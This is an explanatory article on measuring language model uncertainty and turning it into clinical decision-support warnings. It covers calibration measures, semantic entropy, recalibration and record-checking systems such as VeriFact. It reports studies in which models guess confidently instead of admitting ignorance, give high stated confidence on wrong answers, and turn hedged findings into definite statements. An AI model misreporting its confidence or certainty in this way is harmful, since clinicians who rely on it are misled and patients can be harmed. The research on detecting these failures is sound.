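# Turning language model uncertainty into warnings that clinicians can use

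## Clinical decision support, language model errors and the kinds of warning

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about the care of a particular patient. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, where a hospital or clinic keeps its notes, test results and orders. It now includes large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer clinical questions, summarise long records and comment on care plans. Some of what they produce is wrong. A warning on the doubtful part would let the clinician check only that part. Such warnings are hard to build and compare, partly because people use the word "warning" for three different things.

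### Decision support before language models

Older decision support uses rules. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes software that compares facts about the patient with a store of if-then statements and shows the clinician the result. If a doctor orders a drug and the patient's record lists an allergy to it, an alert appears. Similar rules check doses, catch duplicate prescriptions and look for harmful combinations of drugs.

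When a rule misfires, an engineer can usually find the line that caused it and the data that triggered it. But a rule can still fail when data is missing. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients were vaccinated after spleen removal. The alert relied on the problem list, a structured summary of the patient's conditions, which omitted the operation for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned it.

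*The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care* separates active alerts, which the user must act on, from passive ones, which appear without requiring any action. An interruptive alert is an active alert that the clinician must respond to before continuing work. Too many trivial alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss important alerts along with the trivial ones.

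### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

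After writing "amoxicillin 500 mg", a language model is likely to continue with "three times daily", because that phrase often appears in text about this antibiotic. That frequency may be wrong for a patient whose kidneys are failing, even though the sentence reads just as well.

Language models are now trained further towards answers that people prefer, and since 2024 reasoning models have worked through intermediate steps before they answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* (Thomson, Bassett and Krige, 2026) describes both developments and concludes that the models still cannot reliably distinguish true statements from merely plausible ones, except where formal verification is possible. Search tools help, but *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) notes that a model can retrieve the right source and misread it. According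 to that paper, the same mechanism produces accurate and invented content with the same fluency, so readers cannot tell them apart from the prose.

Language models sometimes guess when they should say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces such guesses to two causes. First, some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Second, developers test models in ways that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise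 the score.

Each of the three dates is stated confidently, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. A warning might therefore draw on repeated answers, or on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, because these can indicate a likely error even when a single answer does not.

### Three kinds of warning

The model may give an answer with a low confidence signal, which is a number or phrase that should track how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a doctor asks for the amoxicillin dose in kidney failure, and the model gives a different dose each time the software repeats the question. The software can show the answer with a note that confidence is low, and the doctor can then look up the dose.

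Any warning that depends on a model disagreeing with itself fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions in which a familiar clinical pattern points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain, which makes a brain haemorrhage impossible, but GPT-4o still reasoned that the patient might have one. The researchers asked each model every question 15 times. The best models tested, including o1 (released in 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), got about half right, compared with 66% for five physicians, and each model's repeated answers agreed far more than its accuracy justified. Later models may well do better on these questions.

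Another kind of warning flags statements that the patient's record does not support. For example, a model summarising a hospital stay might write "allergic to penicillin" when the record contains no such allergy. A separate process compares the summary with the record and flags the phrase, however confident the model was. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), physicians annotating model output about published cases marked a similar error, in which a model had wrongly listed an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. When a statement is flagged, the clinician needs to check the chart or ask the patient. The statement may still be true, since the patient may have an allergy that nobody wrote down. The check also misses errors that the summary repeats from the record.

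In the remaining case, the model flags a possible error in the clinician's decision. For example, the software might suggest that a prescribed antibiotic is unnecessary because the notes describe a viral cold. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar alert from AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool in Nairobi clinics, that helped a clinician spot and remove an unneeded antibiotic. But the model's objection may itself be mistaken or rest on something the record does not contain, so a system that challenges decisions needs some way to judge its own challenges.

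Figures for one kind of warning are a poor guide to the others. A false alarm about low confidence means that the model's answer was right, whereas a false alarm about a prescription means that the clinician was right and may have spent time defending a good decision. If all three kinds of warning used the same red icon, the clinician would also have to work out whether to check a drug reference, the chart or the case itself.

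### The model's uncertainty and the patient's

Diagnostic uncertainty is already an ordinary part of medical practice. According to the review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a third of symptoms may never be explained. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. It defines the term as a clinician's subjective sense of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately, a definition the primary care review quotes.

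A model can be rightly confident that a diagnosis is uncertain. Suppose a man arrives an hour after his chest pain began, and his first blood test for heart damage is normal. It is correct to answer that a heart attack is still possible and the test should be repeated, and a good model might say so every time with high confidence. A low-confidence warning on that answer would be a false alarm. In the test by Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 53 of the 100 questions included the option of seeking more clinical data, which was the correct answer when the facts did not yet justify treatment.

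*Before the Clinic* (2025) describes a related statistical distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy data or a complex patient, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limits, such as too few training examples of similar patients. An ambiguous case calls for more evaluation of the patient, while a model outside its competence should abstain (decline to answer). A confidence signal can mix the two kinds of uncertainty. If two diagnoses are equally likely and the software allows only one diagnosis per answer, the model's answers will split between them even when it has missed nothing.

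The opposite confusion is more dangerous, because a model can erase doubt that a clinician deliberately recorded. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 findings, each with a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" indicating how certain it was. Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then wrote handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Given only the basic instruction, they preserved the original level of certainty for 34% to 46% of the findings they kept. They turned 38% to 45% into definite statements, changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", for example. An explicit instruction to preserve hedges helped, but the best result was only 63%.

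Those percentages are approximate. More than a third of the phrases in the collection are firm denials such as "no evidence of" rather than hedges, and two reviewers judged the automatic labelling correct in 82% of the pairs they checked. The direction of the error is still clear, and failure to understand the hedges explains little of it. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level 78% of the time. Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, likewise found that a model's internal activity changes when "is consistent with" becomes "may be consistent with". A check against the record has to compare the hedges as well as the findings, or it will accept "pneumonia" as supported when the record mentions it only as a possibility.

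### Measures of a signal and of a warning

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. They reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4, released in 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning.

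Discrimination is how well a signal ranks wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones, whatever its numerical scale. A signal can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its signal is useless for choosing which answers to check. If another model attaches 99% to every right answer and 97% to every wrong one, its confidence is far too high on the wrong answers, but a cut-off at 98% finds every error.

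A cut-off turns the signal into a warning, and different performance measures then apply. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a serious error, and the software flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong outputs that carry a warning | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable outputs that carry none | 855 of 950, or 90% |
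| Positive predictive value | Share of warnings that point to a real error | 40 of 135, or 30% |

Positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is the measure clinicians experience directly, and it depends on how common errors are. If a better model makes only 10 serious errors per 1,000 summaries, the same sensitivity and specificity yield 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops to about 7%. Improving the model can therefore make its warnings less worth reading, unless someone resets the cut-off.

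Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. It can also lead people to take the absence of an alert as a sign that an order is safe. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe for invented patients, with one dangerous order hidden in each case. The students missed the danger in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. When a faulty version gave no alert for the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed the danger in 78% of cases and left out the safe drug in 64%. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

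Practising doctors show a similar weakness with language models. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, could consult GPT-4o's advice on six cases. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Automation bias may be stronger with fluent prose than with a bare alert, but the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

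### From raw signal to acted-on warning

*MedBayes-Lite* (2025) proposes a software layer that decides when a clinical model should answer and when it should defer. The paper describes the open problem as turning uncertainty into safe clinical behaviour, rather than producing a better uncertainty score. Several steps separate the score from the behaviour, and a warning can fail at any of them.

1. The software obtains a signal: a confidence score, a mismatch with the record or an objection to the plan. A confidently repeated error produces no low score, and a gap in the record can hide a mistake or make a true statement look invented.
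2. Developers test the signal on labelled examples, that is, outputs that reviewers have already judged right or wrong. The reviewers may be mistaken, or the examples may come from an older model or a different group of patients.
3. Someone sets the cut-off. If it is too strict, false alarms pile up; if it is too lax, errors go through unmarked.
4. The software delivers the warning at some point in the visit. Korom and colleagues report that warnings timed for the patient's move to the pharmacy or laboratory came too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan already.
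5. The screen displays it. A vague message, or one attached to a whole page, does not tell the clinician which statement to check or why.
6. The clinician judges it. Alert fatigue leads to the dismissal of true warnings and automation bias to obedience to false ones. Even with a fully correct system, the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous drug in 8% of cases.
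7. The clinician acts, by correcting the dose, amending the summary or stopping the drug. A doctor who has no quick way to verify the point may leave it as it stands.

The share of errors that a warning system corrects is the product of the success rates at each step. If a signal detects 80% of errors, 90% of those warnings arrive in time and clinicians act correctly on half of the warnings they see, the system corrects 36% of the errors.

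## Measuring the model's confidence in its own answer

Suppose a doctor asks a language model what most likely explains sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain in a 60-year-old woman, five days after a hip replacement. The model answers "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung. The software can look for signs of confidence in the probabilities the model assigned to those words, ask the model how sure it is, or repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. It can also examine the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. Some of these methods add almost nothing to the cost, while others increase it tenfold. Several work only if the developer gives access to more than the finished text.

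### Token probabilities

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For a token k with logit ℓₖ,

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so the probability the model gives that letter can serve as its confidence. If the model gives B a probability of 0.85, its confidence in B is 85%. The method needs no extra model calls, but the developer has to release the probabilities. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) left Claude and Gemini out of their comparison in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* because those models' interfaces did not provide the probabilities in 2024. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not obtain them for GPT-5 in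 *When Confidence Fails*.

The software has to combine the probabilities of the many tokens in a written answer. Averaging can hide the one token that matters. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which takes five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first, "Ant", but the rest of the term followed almost automatically, and the average came to 0.754. Multiplying the probabilities reflects the uncertain token better. If the first token has a probability of 0.2 and the other four have 0.9 each, the average is 0.76 but the product is 0.13. However, the product shrinks as answers get longer, so 20 tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36.

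Token probabilities also depend on wording. The model splits the probability of one diagnosis among phrases such as "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung", so each phrase can have a low probability even when their combined probability is high.

### Stated confidence

Software can prompt any language model for a numerical confidence score, because the method needs only the model's text output. The request can go in the original prompt, or the software can send the question and answer back in a second call and request a score from 0 to 100. The model can use words such as "likely" instead, but then someone has to decide what probability each word stands for. In a variant called P(True), the software prompts the model several times to judge whether the answer is true and uses the share of "true" replies as the confidence.

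Stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. The nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested typically gave values between 90 and 100, usually in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence can also change for no clinical reason. Ren and colleagues added a reworded copy of one or two exchanges to simulated consultations, which lengthened the text without changing the facts. Llama-3.1's stated confidence for a given case then varied about three times as much as its average token probability.

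### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

The software can send the same question ten times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers are free to differ. Suppose seven of the ten replies to the doctor's question amount to pulmonary embolism, two say pneumonia and one says heart attack. The simplest signal is the majority's share, 70%. Entropy measures how scattered the whole set is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

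The result is 0 when all ten answers agree and 3.32 bits when all ten differ. A split of seven and three would give 0.88 bits with the same majority share, because the other three answers agree with one another.

This calculation assumes that someone has already sorted the answers by meaning. A program that compared the exact wording might find ten different sentences and report the maximum entropy, even though seven name the same disease. Semantic entropy adds the missing step:

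1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare them in pairs, usually with another language model, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, here 7, 2 and 1.

The method can group answers incorrectly. It should put "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" in the same group but keep "5 mg" and "50 mg" separate, even if the sentences around them are identical. One version of the method weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, so it needs access to those probabilities. The version described above counts answers and does not need that access.

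Asking a model the same question repeatedly takes much more time and computing, especially with reasoning models. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 71 seconds for one GPT-5 answer and almost 16 minutes for ten. Sending the calls at the same time would shorten the wait, but ten answers would still use about 64,000 tokens instead of 6,300. Han and colleagues judged ten repeats roughly sufficient because their results changed little beyond that. Ten is still a small sample for any single question, since a majority share of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

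Han and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence. To calculate their Top Weighted Score, they multiply each answer's share of the responses by its average stated confidence and take the highest result. If the seven pulmonary embolism answers had an average stated confidence of 90%, the score would be 0.7 × 90 = 63.

### Reasoning traces and internal states

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write out often show them doubling back. In one trace about a man with tearing chest pain, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly wrote "Wait" as it tried to match a heart murmur to the diagnosis. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a signal from three features of such traces: the number of tokens, the number of questions the model puts to itself and the number of times it writes "Wait". They fitted a linear regression to answers already marked right or wrong. For a 70-billion-parameter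 version of DeepSeek-R1, with the counts rescaled, it came out as

confidence = 0.83 − 0.09 × length − 0.02 × questions − 0.08 × waits

The signal takes one model call and performed nearly as well as semantic entropy, which took ten. However, it requires the full reasoning trace, which some developers withhold, and it must be refitted for each model. For s1.1-32B, another reasoning model, the coefficient for "Wait" was +0.07, so the same word predicted a correct answer. In less common specialties, the method still worked for DeepSeek-R1 but helped little for s1.1.

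A probe uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token. In its simplest form it is a small classifier,

confidence = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the end of the answer, training on labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe adds almost no computing cost but requires the model's weights, so a hospital cannot build one for a commercial model. Sridhar and colleagues' finding that hedged wording changes a model's activations suggests that they carry usable information, although a hedge in the notes is different from doubt about an answer. None of the 27 methods that Ren and colleagues compared was a probe.

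| Method | Model calls per answer | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text only |
| Agreement among repeats | Often 10 to 20 | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Often 10, plus calls to compare meanings | Text only, or token probabilities for the weighted version |
| Reasoning-trace features | 1 | Full trace and labelled answers |
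| Probe on internal states | 1 | Model weights and labelled answers |

Conformal prediction, which turns such scores into a set of possible answers, belongs with the methods for letting a model decline.

### Calibration and ranking in numbers

Three measures recur in the medical studies, and they can give conflicting results. Suppose, for example, that a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and states only three levels of confidence.

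| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| 94% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It sorts the n answers into M bins by confidence and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The weighted average gap is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.34 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.25. Stated confidence differs from actual accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, which is very poor calibration.

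The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is 0, and this model scores 0.26. It would get a better score, 0.21, if it reported 70% confidence in every answer, even though identical confidence values can't rank the answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,632 of them and 376 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.87, which means the signal ranks errors well even though it is badly calibrated.

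The same split between discrimination and calibration appears in real models. When Testoni and Calixto sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0 and measured semantic entropy, DeepSeek-R1 had the best AUROC of ten models (0.90) and also the worst ECE (0.12).

### Recalibration on local data

A hospital can correct a badly scaled signal without changing the model. It collects the model's answers to its own clinicians' questions, has reviewers label them correct or incorrect, and replaces each raw score with the accuracy observed at that score. In the example, 98% becomes 96%, 94% becomes 60% and 90% becomes 20%. The Brier score drops from 0.26 to 0.12, while the AUROC stays at 0.87 because the answers keep their order. A rule that warns whenever confidence is below 80% flags no answers with the raw scores. With the corrected scores, it flags 50 answers, including 28 of the 30 errors.

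The ECE falls to zero in this example only because the correction was fitted and tested on the same answers. A fair test needs a separate set with enough answers in each group. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, a sample of 50 could easily show anything from 69% to 91%.

Developers who have access to the logits often use temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax step. If the logits of two options differ by 4, the leading option gets 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. Developers choose the T that best fits labelled data. Testoni and Calixto did not apply temperature scaling, partly because their models split and format answers differently, so their calibration figures are for raw signals, which a hospital might be able to improve.

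A calibration correction is specific to the model, prompt and kind of question it was fitted on. Even a change in sampling can make it unreliable. When Testoni and Calixto raised DeepSeek-R1's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the model became less accurate and less well calibrated. Recalibration also cannot make a signal with an AUROC of 0.5 distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Which signals rank errors best

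The newest models in the medical comparisons are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were all released in the second half of 2025 and have since been replaced. The evidence on token probabilities comes from older models. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. For most models, stated confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. For GPT-4o, it reached an AUROC of about 0.7. The token probability of the answer letter did better for every model, with AUROCs from 0.71 for the small Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

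With the best confidence cut-off for GPT-4o, 98% of answers above the cut-off were right, compared with 66% of those below it. The cut-off was 100% when rounded to a whole number, so the useful information was in tiny departures from certainty that a clinician reading the raw figure would not notice. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same questions they used to report the result, so the figures would probably be slightly worse on new questions.

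Token probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single exam letter, because the whole decision falls on one token. Ren and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 for open-ended diagnoses instead. With Llama-3.1, a signal based on token entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on cases adapted from licensing questions and 0.50 on synthetic consultations from the DDXPlus dataset. Stated confidence did best of the existing methods on the synthetic consultations, with an AUROC of 0.67. It also did best on both datasets with GPT-4.1, for which the researchers had no token probabilities.

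Semantic entropy clearly performed best in Testoni and Calixto's benchmark. They tested ten open models, mostly from the Llama 3 generation, on 1,810 questions covering 11 specialties and six question types. Each question had four answer options, and the researchers grouped replies by the option chosen. Their result therefore supports repeated sampling but provides little evidence about how well software can sort free-text clinical answers by meaning.

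Han and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, using 94 ultrasound cases with images and five answer options. Each model answered every case 20 times. The table gives the AUROC of three signals.

| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement (entropy) | Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
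| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

With so few cases, each figure is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, so most of the differences within a row could be chance. The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models. Its stated confidence was close to useless for judging whether an answer was right, but how often it repeated the same answer was informative. The combined score looks best overall, but Han and colleagues devised it after seeing these cases and have not yet tested it on others.

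No method is best in every setting. For a model that returns only text, the safest starting point is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Asking the model to state its confidence takes little extra computation, so that can be tested alongside. Where token probabilities are available and the answer is a single choice, they give a good signal from a single call.

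### Calibration by specialty and task

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. A second call asked each model for its confidence in its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, but came third for accuracy. Gemini 2.5 was second for accuracy, at 90%, but fifth for calibration (ECE 0.094) because it was overconfident.

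Average ECE across the six models ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of that spread may be noise, because each specialty had only 100 questions, and the researchers did not control for difficulty. The spread is still large enough that a single hospital-wide correction could leave some departments with misleading confidence scores.

Changing the task matters more than changing the specialty. Three models appear both in Boie and colleagues' study and in the ultrasound comparison, and the ECE of their stated confidence was far worse on the ultrasound cases:

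| Model | Exam questions (Boie and colleagues) | Ultrasound cases (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.063 | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 | 0.468 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89% of the exam questions and 49% of the ultrasound cases, but its stated confidence did not fall as much as its accuracy. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but it means a vendor's calibration figure from exam questions gives little assurance about how well calibrated a model is on images.

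Ranking varies in the same way. Testoni and Calixto measured semantic entropy for GPT-4.1 and found an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology, 0.75 in gastroenterology and 0.71 in clinical laboratory science, where the model was right 93% of the time. In speech and language pathology it was 0.50. Every model they tested scored close to chance in that subject, so the answer key may contain errors. Questions about procedures and operations were the hardest type for most models. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, trained on biomedical text, was the most accurate on them but had the worst calibration and ranking.

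Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate their own confidence out of 10. They found clinically significant misinformation in 131 answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its confidence at 8 or higher in 62% of its answers with such errors, GPT-4o mini in 94% and Grok 4 in 100%. A warning for scores below 8 would therefore have missed all of Grok 4's clinically significant errors.

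### Mistakes the model repeats

Repeated answers can agree on a mistake, as they did on the misleading puzzles by Kim, Podlasek and colleagues. If a model gives the same wrong diagnosis 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that diagnosis in 60% of cases, and their entropy will then be zero. Taking 100 samples would only estimate the 95% more precisely. Token probabilities have the same weakness, because the answers are sampled from them.

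Ren and colleagues describe how a model's answers can be consistent because of its training data, even when the patient's symptoms don't settle the diagnosis. For example, a patient reports only a fever, which fits flu, a cold or pneumonia. The model has seen flu far more often in its training text, so it answers "flu" nearly every time. The problem is worst for rare diseases, because there is usually a common alternative.

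The ultrasound study showed this effect. The models' repeated answers agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). For Gemini 3 Pro, the most consistent model, the majority answer from 20 attempts was correct in 68 of 94 cases, while the first answer was correct in 70. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the model tended to repeat its errors.

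Rewording the question or shuffling the answer options between samples, as Testoni and Calixto did, can reduce agreement that depends on the layout of the prompt. It does not help when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer despite these changes. Detecting that kind of error requires information from outside the model.

### Missing clinical information

A diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still be premature. Ren and colleagues therefore revealed each case in stages, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full history, and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence score each time. Accuracy rose steadily as information accumulated, and GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose almost exactly in step, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three datasets. These correlations are less impressive than they look because each compares averages at only six stages.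 Stated confidence was much less useful for spotting individual errors than for tracking the amount of information. In the same data, it separated right from wrong diagnoses with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68.

Their own method, MedConf, tries to measure missing evidence directly. The software retrieves passages from medical sources about the disease the model has provisionally diagnosed, then has the model list the expected symptoms by importance. The model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said, and gives a score based on those marks. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored 30 out of 100 because several decisive signs were missing.

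MedConf's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.80, higher than that of the best existing method on both models and all three datasets. Ren and colleagues also ran simulated consultations in which the software kept asking questions until confidence passed a threshold. With average token probability as the signal, it stopped after about 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it stopped after 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time. MedConf reached the same accuracy after 18. Each MedConf score requires several model calls and a literature search, and no clinician has yet used the method with real patients.

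Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested missing information in a cruder way, with 500 MedMCQA questions and five models. In one experiment they added a warning that clinical details might be incomplete, and the models' stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. The researchers count this as a failure, but the questions had not changed and GPT-5 was still right about 83% of the time, so lower confidence would have been less accurate.

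In the other, more worrying experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19% of cases, yet its average confidence fell just 12 points, to 69%, and its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.60. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% rose from 3% to 19% of all questions for GPT-5 and from 18% to 43% for GPT-4o. The new option was not quite accurate, because the question still contained all the clinical facts. A model that worked out the missing answer could not choose it, but it should have reported near-zero confidence in whichever wrong option it picked.

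## Checking generated statements against the patient record and the literature

To catch a mistake that a model repeats every time, the software has to compare the model's output with an outside source. That source is the patient's record for a discharge summary, or a guideline or journal article for a general question about treatment.

### Splitting, searching and judging

Suppose a model writes this discharge summary:

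"Mrs Lee, 71, came to hospital with pneumonia. She received intravenous ceftriaxone and needed oxygen for two days. She went home on amoxicillin tablets, with a chest X-ray booked in six weeks."

Everything matches the record except the X-ray appointment, which the model invented. Software can find the invention in four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, which are short sentences that each assert one thing.
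2. A search program picks out the entries in the record that are most relevant to each claim.
3. A language model acting as a judge compares the claim with those entries and labels it supported, contradicted or not found.
4. The software attaches the label to the words the claim came from.

| Claim | What the search returns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs Lee is 71 | Date of birth | Supported |
| She came to hospital with pneumonia | Admission note, X-ray report | Supported |
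| She received intravenous ceftriaxone | Medication chart | Supported |
| She needed oxygen for two days | Nursing notes, Monday to Wednesday | Supported |
| She went home on amoxicillin tablets | Discharge prescription | Supported |
| She has a chest X-ray booked in six weeks | Only the X-ray from admission | Not found |

The clinician sees a mark on the last phrase and can check the appointment system. If there were a note that Mrs Lee needed no more X-rays, the label would be "contradicted", which is a stronger reason to correct the summary.

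Without the split, the third sentence would get a single label even though half of it is true. But splitting can create errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. From this, the model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out an infection around the eyes, which that test cannot do.

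The judge also needs a rule for hedges. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a claim as contradicted if it is more or less certain than the reference text. A judge that follows this rule should catch the lost hedges that Du and colleagues found in handover summaries.

### VeriFact and its agreement with clinicians

VeriFact, a system from Stanford, follows the same four steps. It also breaks the patient's notes into single facts and retrieves up to 50 of them for each claim. Its labels differ slightly from those in the example. "Not supported" means that the record contradicts or only partly supports the claim, and "not addressed" means that the claim does not appear in the record.

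Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by their doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The researchers divided both accounts into single claims and, separately, into whole sentences. Three clinicians compared each statement with the record, and the majority view became the reference label. This took 1,618 hours in total. The final version of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released in August 2026, contains 13,070 statements.

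The 2025 preprint gives these results for the text that Llama wrote:

| Unit checked | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference label | Agreement between two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

The preprint's abstract compares 92.7% with 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, but one figure is for sentences and the other is for single claims. Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives a later figure of 93.2%, also alongside 88.5%.

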